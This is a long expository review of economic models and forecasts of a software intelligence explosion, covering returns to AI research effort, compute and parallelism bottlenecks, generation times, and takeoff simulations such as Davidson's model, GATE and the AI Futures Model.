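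Research labour is also hard to measure. Ho and Whitfill describe their measure as a count of papers, while Chan and colleagues describe Ho and Whitfill's measure as a count of authors. Either count misses work that spills over from other fields. For instance, language models use "residual connections", an idea that owes a great deal to computer vision. Counting only OpenAI's staff also misses outside work, because the company draws on academic research. A narrow count usually grows faster than a broad one because it starts from a smaller base. Ho and Whitfill therefore suspect that including academic researchers would lower the measured growth of inputs and raise r. But a broad count also includes many people whose work contributes nothing to language models.

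Bloom and colleagues ran into this difficulty with much older technologies. They wanted to study the falling price of light, but could not assemble a series covering all the relevant research, which included work on electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. Erdil and colleagues report a more serious problem: in many cases, no measure of research input fits the data significantly better than assuming that research effort makes no difference. Nobody believes that assumption, but the result shows how little can be learned from such data about the exact value of λ.

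Other omissions probably make the estimates too low. Most of the estimates cover only pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a language model. They leave out post-training, which refines the model, and the software that lets it use tools, though much recent progress has come from these. Ho and Whitfill also assumed that software had improved at a constant rate, though they think the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may have sped it up. If total output grew faster than the estimates allow but inputs did not, r is higher than estimated.

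The equation E = kA requires running efficiency (usually called inference efficiency), which determines how many AI researchers can run on a given stock of chips. Ho and Whitfill instead measured training efficiency, which gives developers more capable systems rather than more copies. Their use of the equation is valid only if doubling training efficiency is equivalent to doubling the number of researchers, an assumption Chan and colleagues call potentially questionable. If doubling training efficiency were equivalent to adding only 50% more researchers, r would have to exceed 1.71 for progress to accelerate, and the estimate for computer vision would be well below that. If it were equivalent to tripling the number of researchers, an r of 0.63 would be enough.

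Tadepalli tried to avoid this problem by measuring running efficiency as directly as he could. In his main source, the computing power that open models need to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science fell about 3.2-fold a year, after allowing for better hardware. Dividing that rate by the growth of staff at AI laboratories gives an r of about 1.36. Because the source covers few models and a short period, he pooled it with three estimates of training efficiency, which lowered r to 1.07. At that value, each doubling of total research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the twofold gain needed to support the next doubling.

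To see how much the uncertainty mattered, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges. He also required AI to take over the remaining research tasks fast enough, a condition the simple equation assumes is met. An explosion occurred in 49% of the runs, though he warns against reading this figure as a probability. It occurred in none of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the result, far more than knowing any other input. Better measurements inside AI companies could therefore settle much of this dispute.

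Counting researchers is a crude way to measure research effort. Taken literally, the equation implies that enough copies of a weak system could replace a brilliant one. Ho and Whitfill doubt that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a 2019 language model whose writing was barely coherent, would have much effect on the world. If insight matters more than numbers, gains in ability would add more research effort than the equation allows. Ord points out that the equation describes an explosion of labour, and treats it as something like a lower bound because AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent. But Ho and Whitfill note that intelligence has plausibly grown more slowly than efficiency, so r could be lower if it measured output by intelligence.

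Economists also tested the equation under very different conditions, with inputs and outputs that grew by a few per cent a year. If AI took over research tomorrow, the workforce at a leading company might jump from thousands to millions. With λ at 1.40, a thousandfold jump would speed progress up about 16,000-fold, and software quality would double every 12 minutes. Chan and colleagues avoid this implausible result by starting their example at today's pace. Ho and Whitfill attribute it to the equation's lack of any limit on how much research can happen at once. In practice, experiments take time to run, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

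### What the early phase has to do

In this equation, the growth rate at any moment depends only on the current level of A and the two exponents, not on how A reached that level. A lucky breakthrough in the first month therefore moves a developer further along the curve without changing its shape.

Under this equation, an explosion therefore doesn't have to start with a burst of progress. In the 17-month example, the first doubling takes as long as it does at today's pace, while the last three of the nine doublings together take about two months. An observer who expected rapid progress from the start would see little in the first half-year and might wrongly conclude that no explosion was happening. An observer could also mistake a temporary speedup for an explosion. Even if r is below 1, the sudden jump in the size of the workforce when automation arrives could make progress much faster,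 but progress would then slow down from that higher speed.

The early phase does need an r above 1 when AI takes over the research. Past estimates may be a poor guide, because a field's r could by then be lower or higher than it was over the preceding decade. Tadepalli notes that researchers have already collected some of the easiest gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between the size of a model and the amount of data used to train it. They can do each of these only once. But a new approach can open up fresh gains. The efficiency of Stockfish, a leading chess program, jumped in 2020 when its developers added neural networks.

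The value of r also has to stay above 1 for long enough. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches the limits of computation and physics, but nobody knows how much progress is possible before then. Suppose that in their example r drops from 1.39 to 0.72 after only three doublings. Progress would peak at about 2.25 times its starting pace, and the next three doublings would take 2.6, 3.4 and 4.5 months. After 21 months, software would be 64 times as good as at the start and progress would be back at its original pace. The same gain would have taken 27 months without any acceleration, only six months longer. To reach the tenfold pace, r has to stay above 1 while software quality rises about 370-fold on roughly the same stock of chips.

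## What could slow the acceleration: time, compute, data and tasks that resist automation

The 17-month example from Chan and colleagues assumes that more research labour always means faster progress. AI research also needs time for training runs that last months, chips for experiments, people for the jobs AI can't do, and data to learn from. A shortage of any of these could keep progress from ever getting much faster than it is today. It could also end an early burst after a few doublings, or just delay it.

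### How long each round takes

In the equation behind that example, an improvement made in the morning speeds up research by the afternoon. Ord objects that AI improves in steps, because developers have to design, train and test a system before it can help build the next one. He compares the process to feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume climbs in steps of that length however powerful the amplifier is.

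What would a stepwise loop need in order to reach infinity at a finite date? Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the generation times of successive rounds, and let A be the system's ability. Ord proves that growth is singular if and only if both of these conditions hold:

- The sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite.
- A would pass every finite level if the rounds went on for ever.

Each round adds a finite amount, so A is still finite after any finite number of rounds. A can become infinite by some date only if the system completes infinitely many rounds before then, which requires the lengths of the rounds to have a finite sum. If they do, and the total gain has no ceiling, A will have passed every level by that date.

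However large the gains per round, ability can't become infinite by a fixed date unless the rounds get shorter. If every round took three months and each one multiplied ability by a larger number than the last, ability would grow very fast but still be finite on every date. If the rounds shrank fast enough, ability would grow without limit by a fixed date even if each round added only a single point.

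Ord's simplest illustration comes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI systems taking over the work that kept computing speeds doubling. Suppose the first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then run on chips that are twice as fast, so they finish the next doubling in one year, the one after that in six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

After four years, computing speed would be infinite. The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that the machines don't have to double in speed each time. It would be enough if the nth generation were n² times as fast as the first, but n times as fast would not quite be enough.

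Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times could shrink towards zero. Each kind of improvement probably takes some minimum time. The table shows Solomonoff's example with minimum doubling times of three months and one year.

| Doublings of computing speed | Months elapsed, no minimum | Months elapsed, 3-month minimum | Months elapsed, 12-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
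| 2 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| 3 | 42 | 42 | 48 |
| 4 | 45 | 45 | 60 |
| 5 | 46.5 | 48 | 72 |
| 10 | just under 48 | 63 | 132 |
| 20 | just under 48 | 93 | 252 |

Either minimum prevents computer speed from becoming infinite, but they affect the early years very differently. With a three-month minimum, the first four doublings are unaffected, and computers are still about a thousand times faster after 63 months, a gain that would have taken 20 years at the original pace. With a 12-month minimum, the pace increases only once, from a doubling every two years to a doubling every year.

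For AI, the minimum time depends on the kind of improvement. Ord's examples range from seconds, for rewriting the software that surrounds a model, to months for better pre-training and decades for a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips. The quickest loops affect only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so he expects them to run out of gains soon if nothing else changes. Training runs are the most important slow step, and Chan and colleagues put the longest at three months or more. They suggest that developers could get round this by improving one model through post-training instead of starting again, or by using more efficient training to reach the same ability sooner. Nobody knows how much either would help. In one early example, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI system that searches for better algorithms, cut the training time of language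 models by 1% (cited in Whitfill and Wu, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, 2025).

Shortening each round by even 1% would satisfy the condition on generation times. If the first round took three months and each later round took 1% less time than the one before, the rounds would add up to 300 months, and ability could reach infinity in 25 years. If the second round instead took half as long as the first, the third a third as long, the fourth a quarter as long, and so on, the total would grow without limit, so ability could never reach infinity in a finite time. Yet the tenth round would end in month 9, compared with month 29 on the 1% schedule. Ord's theorem classifies schedules by their long-run behaviour, and the one it classifies as less explosive could be much harder to respond to in the first year.

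His account of a plausible explosion is more useful for judging the early stretch. He divides it into four phases, numbered from zero:

- **Phase 0.** Humans do the research, and progress is exponential.
- **Phase 1.** AI does more and more of the work, generation times fall towards machine speed, and the growth rate climbs.
- **Phase 2.** Generation times can fall no further, so progress is exponential again but much faster than before.
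- **Phase 3.** Ability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

Only phase 1 is faster than exponential. Growth therefore accelerates from one steady rate to another, and the importance of this change depends on how high the second rate is and how long it lasts. The ceiling in phase 3 could be far below the limits of physics. Ord suggests it could be set by the best that silicon chips or neural networks can do, by gaps in the training data, or by flaws in the AI system that began the process.

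A minimum generation time therefore limits how fast an early burst can become, but it doesn't prevent one unless it is close to the time a generation takes now. Ord finds this only slightly reassuring, because even a tenfold speed-up that left the shape of the curve unchanged would bring many of the same dangers. Each release would be a bigger jump from the last, and society would lose the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do.

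### Research that has to happen in order

More researchers help only if there is useful work for them to do at the same time. The equation behind the 17-month example puts no limit on how much work can be done in parallel. Philip Trammell's paper *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* (2026) adds one. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that an r above 1 is enough for an explosion in the conventional model, but with a limit on parallel work, whether one happens also depends on another quantity.

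A variation on the 17-month example shows how much the limit could matter. It keeps r at 1.39 but assumes that no more than eight times the starting workforce can do useful work at once. The first three doublings of software quality take 4.5, 3.4 and 2.6 months, as before. After that, additional AI researchers contribute nothing and ideas keep getting harder to find, so the next three doublings take 3.3, 6.7 and 13.4 months. The pace of progress peaks at 2.25 times its starting level, then falls back to that level after little more than one further doubling.

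But AI researchers can work faster as well as in greater numbers. A chain of ten discoveries, each dependent on the last, takes a tenth as long if every researcher thinks ten times as fast. This helps only while thinking is the slow part of the work. Chan and colleagues accept that researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and that physical hardware has a limited speed.

A limit on parallel work ends a burst early. How large the burst gets before then depends on how far the limit is above today's workforce and whether better tools raise the limit. The factor of eight above is only an illustration. If the real factor were in the thousands, the limit would hardly affect the early phase.

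### Chips for experiments

A laboratory with ten times as many researchers and the same number of chips could use labour in place of some computing power by planning its experiments more carefully, dropping weak ideas sooner and running smaller tests. But it would still need computing power to run the experiments, and sceptics of a software intelligence explosion think that this will soon limit progress.

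Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 0, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, as with taxis and drivers, where extra drivers are no use without extra taxis. If σ is above 1, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is between 0 and 1, adding researchers increases research effort, but only up to a limit set by the stock of chips. For example, if σ is 0.5 and researchers and chips start with equal weight, having ten times as many researchers with the same chips multiplies total research effort by 1.8, and having a thousand times as many multiplies it by just under 2.

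Whitfill and Wu added σ to the standard equation and worked out when software progress would explode on a fixed stock of chips. In the notation used earlier, where λ is the benefit of extra researchers and β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find, they found three cases:

- If σ is above 1, an explosion needs λ to exceed β, which is the familiar condition that r is above 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, only labour's share of the research effort counts. If computing power has two-thirds of the weight, r has to be above 3.
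- If σ is below 1, β has to be negative, so ideas must get easier to find as software improves.

Whitfill and Wu think the last condition is fairly implausible, because it would mean human researchers could produce an explosion without AI. So if σ is below 1, an r of 1.39 or even 1.89 is not enough to cause one.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, which measures how easily computing power and researchers can replace each other, from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a laboratory buys much more computing power per researcher when computing power becomes cheaper relative to wages, it must be able to replace one with the other fairly easily. They found that computing power per researcher rose by about 2.58% for every 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing power. That gives a σ of about 2.58, which means chips would not be a bottleneck.

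They then counted experiments instead of raw computing power. A test on a small model may not show what will work on a large one, so researchers might need experiments that grow along with the largest training runs. Computation became cheaper over the decade, but training runs grew so much that the cost of one experiment near the frontier rose faster than wages. On this measure, they estimated σ at −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the value in the example of the taxis and drivers. If σ is 0, extra AI researchers would achieve almost nothing without extra chips.

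Both estimates rest on 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The estimate based on experiments is especially weak. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, the ratio in a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of frontier-scale experiments a company can run is its research computing divided by its training computing, so this assumption makes that number the same for every company and year. They acknowledge the result could be "badly wrong".

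The more optimistic estimate isn't secure either. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power in a different way, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, although they describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check they ran. The lower figure is too imprecise to distinguish from 1, the value at which the conclusion changes. They also point out that allowing for the size of training runs changed the estimate completely, which should not have happened if the first version were correct.

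Better algorithms don't automatically remove the compute bottleneck. They reduce the compute each experiment needs, but they also make the frontier training run more powerful in the same proportion, so a company can still run only the same number of experiments at the new frontier. Better extrapolation from small models to large ones would help more. If researchers could trust results from models a thousandth of the size, they could run a thousand experiments with the compute now needed for one. Chan and colleagues note that researchers already predict some properties of large models from very small ones. A single improvement of this kind would make research faster without making it accelerate, however, and the bottleneck would disappear only if AI systems kept getting better at extrapolating.

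Experiments also compete for chips with the AI systems doing the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates the computing power developers need for experiments, for running AI systems and for training new ones. A shortage of any of the three can weaken the link between better AI and faster research. The estimate that OpenAI could run about 20 million AI researchers assumes they would use all the computing power the company has for running models. If each of them also had an experiment to run, most of the experiments would have to wait for chips.

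Limited compute is the constraint most likely to prevent an early burst altogether, because a software explosion by definition has to run on roughly the chips that exist when it starts. With σ near 0 there would be no burst, and with σ at 0.5 there would be a modest jump and then a plateau. With σ well above 1, the fixed supply of chips would hardly slow it. The evidence doesn't yet favour any of these values strongly enough to rely on, and we would learn more from a few controlled trials inside AI companies than from another decade of payroll data.

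### The tasks left over

The discussion so far has assumed that AI can do every research task and is limited only by time and chips. The condition that r is above 1 starts from the same assumption. Tadepalli instead models AI research as many tasks, some of which only people can do. In his model, AI systems can improve by becoming more capable, meaning they can do a larger share of the tasks, or more efficient, meaning each chip gets through more work on the tasks they can already do.

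He treats the tasks as complements, since excellent code can't make up for a badly chosen experiment. The people doing the remaining tasks therefore limit the whole effort. If AI can do a share a of the tasks, then even with unlimited AI labour, research capacity can't exceed

human-only capacity × (1 − a)^(−1/(1−σ))

where σ now measures how well one task can replace another. The table gives the ceiling for tasks that can't replace one another at all and for Tadepalli's central value of 0.61.

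| Share of tasks AI can do | Ceiling if σ = 0 | Ceiling if σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times human-only capacity | 6 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 62 times |
| 90% | 10 times | about 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | about 134,000 times |

If AI could do half the tasks, millions of AI researchers might raise capacity no more than sixfold. That would still be a large jump, but it would not lead to further acceleration unless AI took over more tasks. Automating more tasks would not be enough either, because a fixed amount of AI labour would have to be divided among them. In Tadepalli's model, total capacity never exceeds the human workforce plus the equivalent number of AI researchers, so efficiency gains have to keep increasing the number of AI researchers.

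An explosion therefore requires two returns to be above 1, so the weaker one determines the outcome. The return on efficiency is 1.07, the figure from the comparison of estimates of r. The return on capability is the number of times the ceiling doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Tadepalli's central estimate is 3.45, though the 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22.

To estimate the second return, Tadepalli needed to know how quickly AI is taking over research tasks. Nobody measures this directly, so he used the time horizon, a measure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. By METR's figures, it has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributed 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to more computing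 power. From the time people took on METR's 96 tasks, he calculated that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs a person. Each doubling of cumulative research effort then cuts the human share by a factor of about 2.5 and raises the ceiling about 11-fold.

On these numbers, slow efficiency gains are a bigger obstacle than hard-to-automate tasks. Efficiency was the weaker of the two returns in 80% of his simulations. Slow efficiency gains alone prevented an explosion in 37% of all simulations, while slow automation alone did so in only 7%.

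The result depends on the assumption that tasks resist automation because they are long, but some may resist for other reasons. Deciding which of three research directions deserves the next six months of computing time might take an experienced scientist an afternoon, and nobody could check the answer until much later. If even a few per cent of the work is like that, the human share would stop shrinking however long the time horizon became. Tadepalli's model may also understate the acceleration, because it treats an AI system with better research judgement than any human as merely more efficient at that task, which leaves out an explosion that starts from superhuman judgement. The model also leaves out experiments and never reaches full automation.

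Tasks that AI can't yet do would cut an early burst of progress short, and how far it gets would depend on how many of them remain when it begins. If AI then took over those tasks one by one, the burst could resume, in which case they would only have delayed it. Chan and colleagues point out that nobody has good data on which tasks will resist automation or how much they will limit progress.

These limits could matter less if AI also automates the design and manufacture of chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) models AI as one sector in an economy where progress in each field contributes to progress in the others. According to Chan and colleagues' summary of the result, fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle set off explosive growth even if some tasks resist automation.

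Two weak feedback loops can combine into a strong one because doubling a company's computing power doubles its AI workforce, just as doubling the efficiency of its software does. Suppose that each doubling of research effort yields 0.7 doublings of software efficiency and 0.5 doublings of computing power. Neither gain alone is enough to sustain acceleration, but together they yield 1.2 doublings of the workforce, which is enough.

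This combination does little to support the claim that the opening months will be decisive. New chips and data centres take years to build, so the hardware loop would start late. The combination makes a long acceleration more likely and gives rivals and governments time to see it coming, unless AI first shortens construction times too.

### Practice in the real world

All the models above measure progress by a single quantity and assume that rapid gains in AI research will become gains in everything else. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) accepts that AI may come to do all AI research but doubts that a superintelligence able to cure Alzheimer's disease or run a large company would soon follow. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people target it.

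Reed starts from the claim that most skills take practice, for AI as well as for people. Coding is unusual because the text programmers write is the work itself. For most other jobs, the internet holds descriptions and advice but no record of the steps. He compares learning from such text to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Companies now fill the gaps by hand. Mechanize, which builds practice environments for AI systems, says an engineer spends a week on each one to correct a single failure.

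One objection is that future systems will learn from far fewer examples, as people do. Reed answers that even a thousandfold improvement in learning efficiency doesn't help when the relevant data don't exist. He also doubts how much algorithms have improved so far, since much of the apparent progress seems to have come from better data.

Reed gives two reasons to doubt that an automated laboratory could simulate the missing experience. First, the AI researchers would need a way to tell whether their successors were really improving at, say, winning elections, and a test written inside the data centre might reward the wrong thing. He points to SWE-bench, a set of real software problems used to test AI systems, where human maintainers would have rejected almost half the solutions that passed automatic grading. His second, more speculative reason comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Customers'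 preferences become known only as they choose between real products, so no simulator can supply that information in advance.

The last possible way around the shortage of real-world data is a system that learns on the job, which could leave the data centre knowing little about the world and learn what it needs within days. Reed replies that the lab would need a wide range of real problems to find out which learning method works best. He allows that an AI company could instead recreate parts of the economy itself, for example by building factories and paying workers to wear cameras and motion sensors, but he expects that to be slow and expensive.

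Chan and colleagues share some of his premises. They expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028, and they doubt that people can write useful demonstrations for systems that surpass them. But they point out that recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied on data that models generate themselves. The models attempt problems, an automatic check shows which attempts succeed, and the models learn from the results. The supply of such data has no obvious limit, and AI research suits the method well because an AI system can change a training program, run it and measure whether the change helped.

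That is a good reply to the claim that a lack of data will stop the improvement loop, but it only partly answers Reed, who already treats coding as an exception. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that progress in fields such as biology might have to rely on slower, noisier or more expensive feedback. Ord doubts that even unlimited computing power would make present systems excel where no algorithm can grade the answer. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) argues that AI's effect on any kind of research depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the remaining bottlenecks are. These can differ greatly between software and cancer treatment.

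Reed's argument is weakest when he extends it from today's training methods to any method an automated laboratory could invent. He calls one of his central claims partly a guess, and his main evidence that skills transfer poorly between domains is that AI companies haven't shown otherwise. People do transfer a good deal from one field to another, and a system that learned more efficiently might need only a few weeks of practice where current systems need a million examples. It would still have to get that practice somewhere, and a clinical trial would take just as long.

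If Reed is right, limits on data would barely slow an early burst in AI research but would narrow the range of abilities it produces. The laboratory would have systems that were extraordinary at programming and mathematics long before it had systems that were good at military command or drug development. Those wider abilities would develop only as fast as customers, hospitals and armies let the systems practise. Hacking is the troubling exception, because an attacker can practise on copies of real software and see at once whether the attack worked.

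## Simulations of the whole takeoff

In a real takeoff, the research workforce, the supply of chips and the share of tasks AI can do would all change at once, and each would affect the others. Several forecasters have built simulations that model all three together. Most use some version of the equation in which research effort improves software while ideas get harder to find. The simulations differ in when they begin, which quantities can grow, and which numbers their makers had to guess.

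### From a fifth of all jobs to all of them

Tom Davidson built one of the earliest simulations of a whole takeoff, his compute-centric model, in January 2023. He defined takeoff as the time between AI that could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. AI counts as able to do a job if it is clever enough, whether or not any company has put it to work.

The model ranks every AI system by effective compute, the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. Astral Codex Ten explains that the key input is the gap on this scale between the 20% system and the 100% system. Davidson thought the gap could hardly exceed nine orders of magnitude (powers of ten). It might be less than one, since the brains of people who could do only a fifth of jobs are not much smaller than anyone else's. He settled on a range of one to nine, with most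 weight around four.

The simulation then runs in a loop. Investors pay for bigger training runs, AI takes over more of the research on software and chips, and the results raise effective compute, which lets AI take over still more. Davidson allowed for bottlenecks by setting a parameter, ρ, to −0.5, equivalent to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.67. At that value, a shortage of one input limits how much the others can contribute.

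A sample calculation quoted by Astral Codex Ten shows why progress becomes so fast late in the takeoff. Suppose 20,000 good researchers now double the quality of AI software every two years, which is 40,000 researcher-years per doubling. By the time human-level AI exists, each doubling might take 100 times as much work, or 4 million researcher-years. But a tenth of the computing power that trained such a system could run 100 million copies of it. Dividing the work among those copies gives a doubling in about two weeks, though the figure in the original calculation is a month.

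In Davidson's central case, AI goes from being able to do 20% of jobs to 100% in about three years, and superintelligence follows 1 to 12 months later. The three-year figure depends heavily on how much more effective compute AI needs to do 100% of jobs than to do 20%. Davidson expected effective compute to grow about tenfold a year for a while, so without any help from AI, it would take a year to grow by one order of magnitude and nine years to grow by nine.

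His dates now look too late. He expected investors to recognize AI's importance around 2034 and human-level AI to arrive around 2040. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), his model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data on computing power and algorithms.

### Growth paid for by investment

Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) extends Davidson's design to the automation of the whole economy. According to Planned Obsolescence, a blog by the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, the model is also based on the gap in effective compute between 20% automation and full automation, but it measures takeoff by world output.

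GATE's most important change from Davidson's model is in how research is funded. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to their scenario AI 2027, explain that software research in GATE depends on how much of world output goes into it. In Davidson's model, more efficient software can immediately be used for further research. Without that link, GATE produces a gentler takeoff, although it reaches human-level AI somewhat sooner, in 2034 with its median settings.

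GATE also caps the total gain in software efficiency, by default at 10,000 times today's level, whereas Davidson allowed a trillion-fold gain. If efficiency triples every year, as it roughly has at leading laboratories, a 10,000-fold gain takes a little over eight years and a trillion-fold gain takes about 25. Under GATE's default, a software explosion could therefore produce at most about eight years' worth of progress at the current pace, however quickly it happened.

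Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett defended this emphasis on the wider economy. They argued that research explains only about 20% of the growth in labour productivity, and that most of the rest comes from workers having more equipment. They also thought that AI might automate ordinary work before research, because research needs such a broad set of abilities. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that companies have strong incentives to automate AI research early and plenty of data for doing so, and that coding was already among the jobs most exposed to automation. Programmers' heavy use of AI supports Kokotajlo and Lifland on the order of automation, but it doesn't show how large the resulting gains would be.

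Neither Davidson nor Epoch claims that these models are reliable near or beyond full automation, which is where people who predict a fast takeoff expect most of the change to happen.

### How many years fit into one

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) start by assuming that AI has taken over AI research. They then ask how many years of ordinary progress would fit into one year with no additional computing power. The answer depends on the returns to research effort, r, and on how far software can improve before it reaches its limits.

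Before this work was published, Kokotajlo and Lifland reported that Davidson saw a 50% chance of at least three years of progress happening in one year. Davidson counted three years of progress as roughly three to four orders of magnitude of effective compute. His estimate of r had fallen from 2 in 2022 to 1.2, so a fairly small overestimate could mean there would be no acceleration at all.

Kokotajlo and Lifland thought 1.2 was much too low and used a central value of about 4. They disagree with Davidson partly about how to measure progress. Davidson mainly measures how much less computing power new algorithms need to match old results. One could instead measure how much more computing power old algorithms would need to match new results, which might be an enormous amount. Kokotajlo and Lifland compare this with chess, where Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years and still lose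 to the best programs. Davidson doubled r to allow for such gains. Kokotajlo and Lifland considered this insufficient, and they may be right, but nobody can run the old algorithms at that scale to find out.

The distance to the limits is even less certain. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* based its estimate on people's guesses, given in interviews and reviewed by others, about how far AI could surpass the efficiency of the human brain. One author explained this in a reply to a reader. He accepted that the true uncertainty was far wider than the range in the simulations, and that a wider range would make "really dramatic intelligence explosions" more likely.

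### A century of research in ten months

The takeoff forecast for AI 2027 divides the path to superintelligence into stages. The first is a superhuman coder, which does the work of a company's best programmer 30 times as fast and can run as many copies. The second is a superhuman AI researcher, which can also choose and interpret experiments as well as the best human. The third is a superintelligent AI researcher, which exceeds the best human researcher by twice the margin between the best and the company's median researcher. The last is superintelligence, which has a comparable advantage over the best humans at every cognitive task.

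For each stage, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long humans would take without AI help and with no growth in computing power. They then estimated how many times faster AI would make software progress at each milestone, and let the multiplier rise exponentially in between. If humans would need H years for a stage and the multiplier rises from a to b as the work proceeds, the calendar time in years is

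H × (1 − a/b) / (a × ln(b/a))

This formula roughly reproduces their published time for each stage when it uses their central estimates.

| Stage | Years for humans alone | Multiplier | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman researcher | 4 | 5 to 25 | 4.8 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent researcher | 19 | 25 to 250 | 3.6 months |
| Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 1.9 months |
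| Whole path | 118 | 5 to 2,000 | 10.3 months |

The full simulation draws the human-only times from wide ranges and gives a median of about a year from the superhuman coder to superintelligence. If the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, the 80% interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100.

The later stages are particularly sensitive to the guess of how long humans would need to improve an AI from the level of a company's median researcher to that of its best. Kokotajlo and Lifland supposed that this would take five years, after ten years of research to reach the median level. Total research would have to grow by half, from 10 years to 15. They defined the next stage as twice as large, so the total would have to grow by half twice more, from 15 years to about 34, which takes 19 more years of research. If the guess were ten years instead of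 five, total research would have to double from 10 years to 20, and then double twice more, from 20 to 80. The next stage would take 60 years instead of 19.

They treated the last stage as about 1.5 times as large as the one before it. The table changes only the original guess, not the multipliers. Its second row differs slightly from the earlier figures because the published estimates are medians from simulations.

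| Human-only years from median to best researcher | Human-only years from superhuman researcher to superintelligence | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 16 days |
| 5 | 99 | 5 months |
| 10 | 620 | 1.9 years |
| 25 | about 18,000 | 36 years |

Doubling the guess from five years to ten lengthens the takeoff from months to nearly two years. The lowest and highest values in the table are the ends of Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval for this number. The 36-year result is unrealistic because it assumes that nobody adds computing power in that time, but it shows that there would be almost no software-only takeoff if ideas got harder to find at that rate.

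### When research taste sets the pace

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, replaced this forecast with the AI Futures Model, a single model of the years before and after automation. It has three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding, at a date estimated largely by extrapolating METR's time horizon. In the second, AI matches the best humans in "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions and learning from experiments. In the third, AI does all the research. Unlike the earlier forecast, the model includes computing power for experiments and lets the total supply of computing power grow.

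The most important unknown is whether better taste alone could keep shortening the time between doublings of research speed. The AI Futures Project measures this by b, the length of one doubling divided by the length of the one before. In the simplest case

b = 2^(1/r − 1)

so b is below 1 when r is above 1. For the old AI 2027 forecast b was about 0.7, while the new model's median is 1.2. If the first doubling took three months, eight doublings would take about nine months with b at 0.7 and just over four years with b at 1.2.

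Growing computing power and better coding make takeoff in the full model faster than b alone implies. With Eli Lifland's settings, the model gave a 26% chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year and a 43% chance within three years. He raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model omits the automation of chip production and the possibility that researchers would switch to work that needs fewer experiments. *Will AGI Come in 2031 and ASI in 2034?* (Isshiki, 2026) gives the model's central dates as May 2031 for automated coding and July 2034 for superintelligence, just over three years apart.

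The takeoff was slower mainly because the modellers lowered their estimate of how quickly AI improves at research taste. They based the new estimate on how fast AI systems had moved through the range of human ability on various measures. This is better evidence than they had before, but progress on tests may poorly predict progress in judging which experiment to run next.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's dates slightly earlier again. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reports a further move to earlier dates after new findings from METR. He disagrees with the group about the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027, which he puts at somewhat under 50%.

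In the model, takeoffs that start earlier tend to be shorter. b was lower than in the AI 2027 forecast in 35% of the runs that reached a superhuman coder in 2027, compared with 17% of all runs. But Kokotajlo doubts this link. He argues that if automation came later, far more computing power would have accumulated by then, and takeoff might be extremely fast.

### Where most of the gain falls

These models disagree about how much of the progress happens in a short period after AI takes over research.

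| Model | Takeoff runs from | Central result | Where the gain falls | Assumption with a large effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's compute-centric model | 20% of jobs to 100% | About 3 years | Spread over several years, then steep | Gap in effective compute |
| GATE | Partial to full automation, measured by world output | Gentler than Davidson's, with human-level AI in 2034 | Spread across the economy | Research depends on investment |
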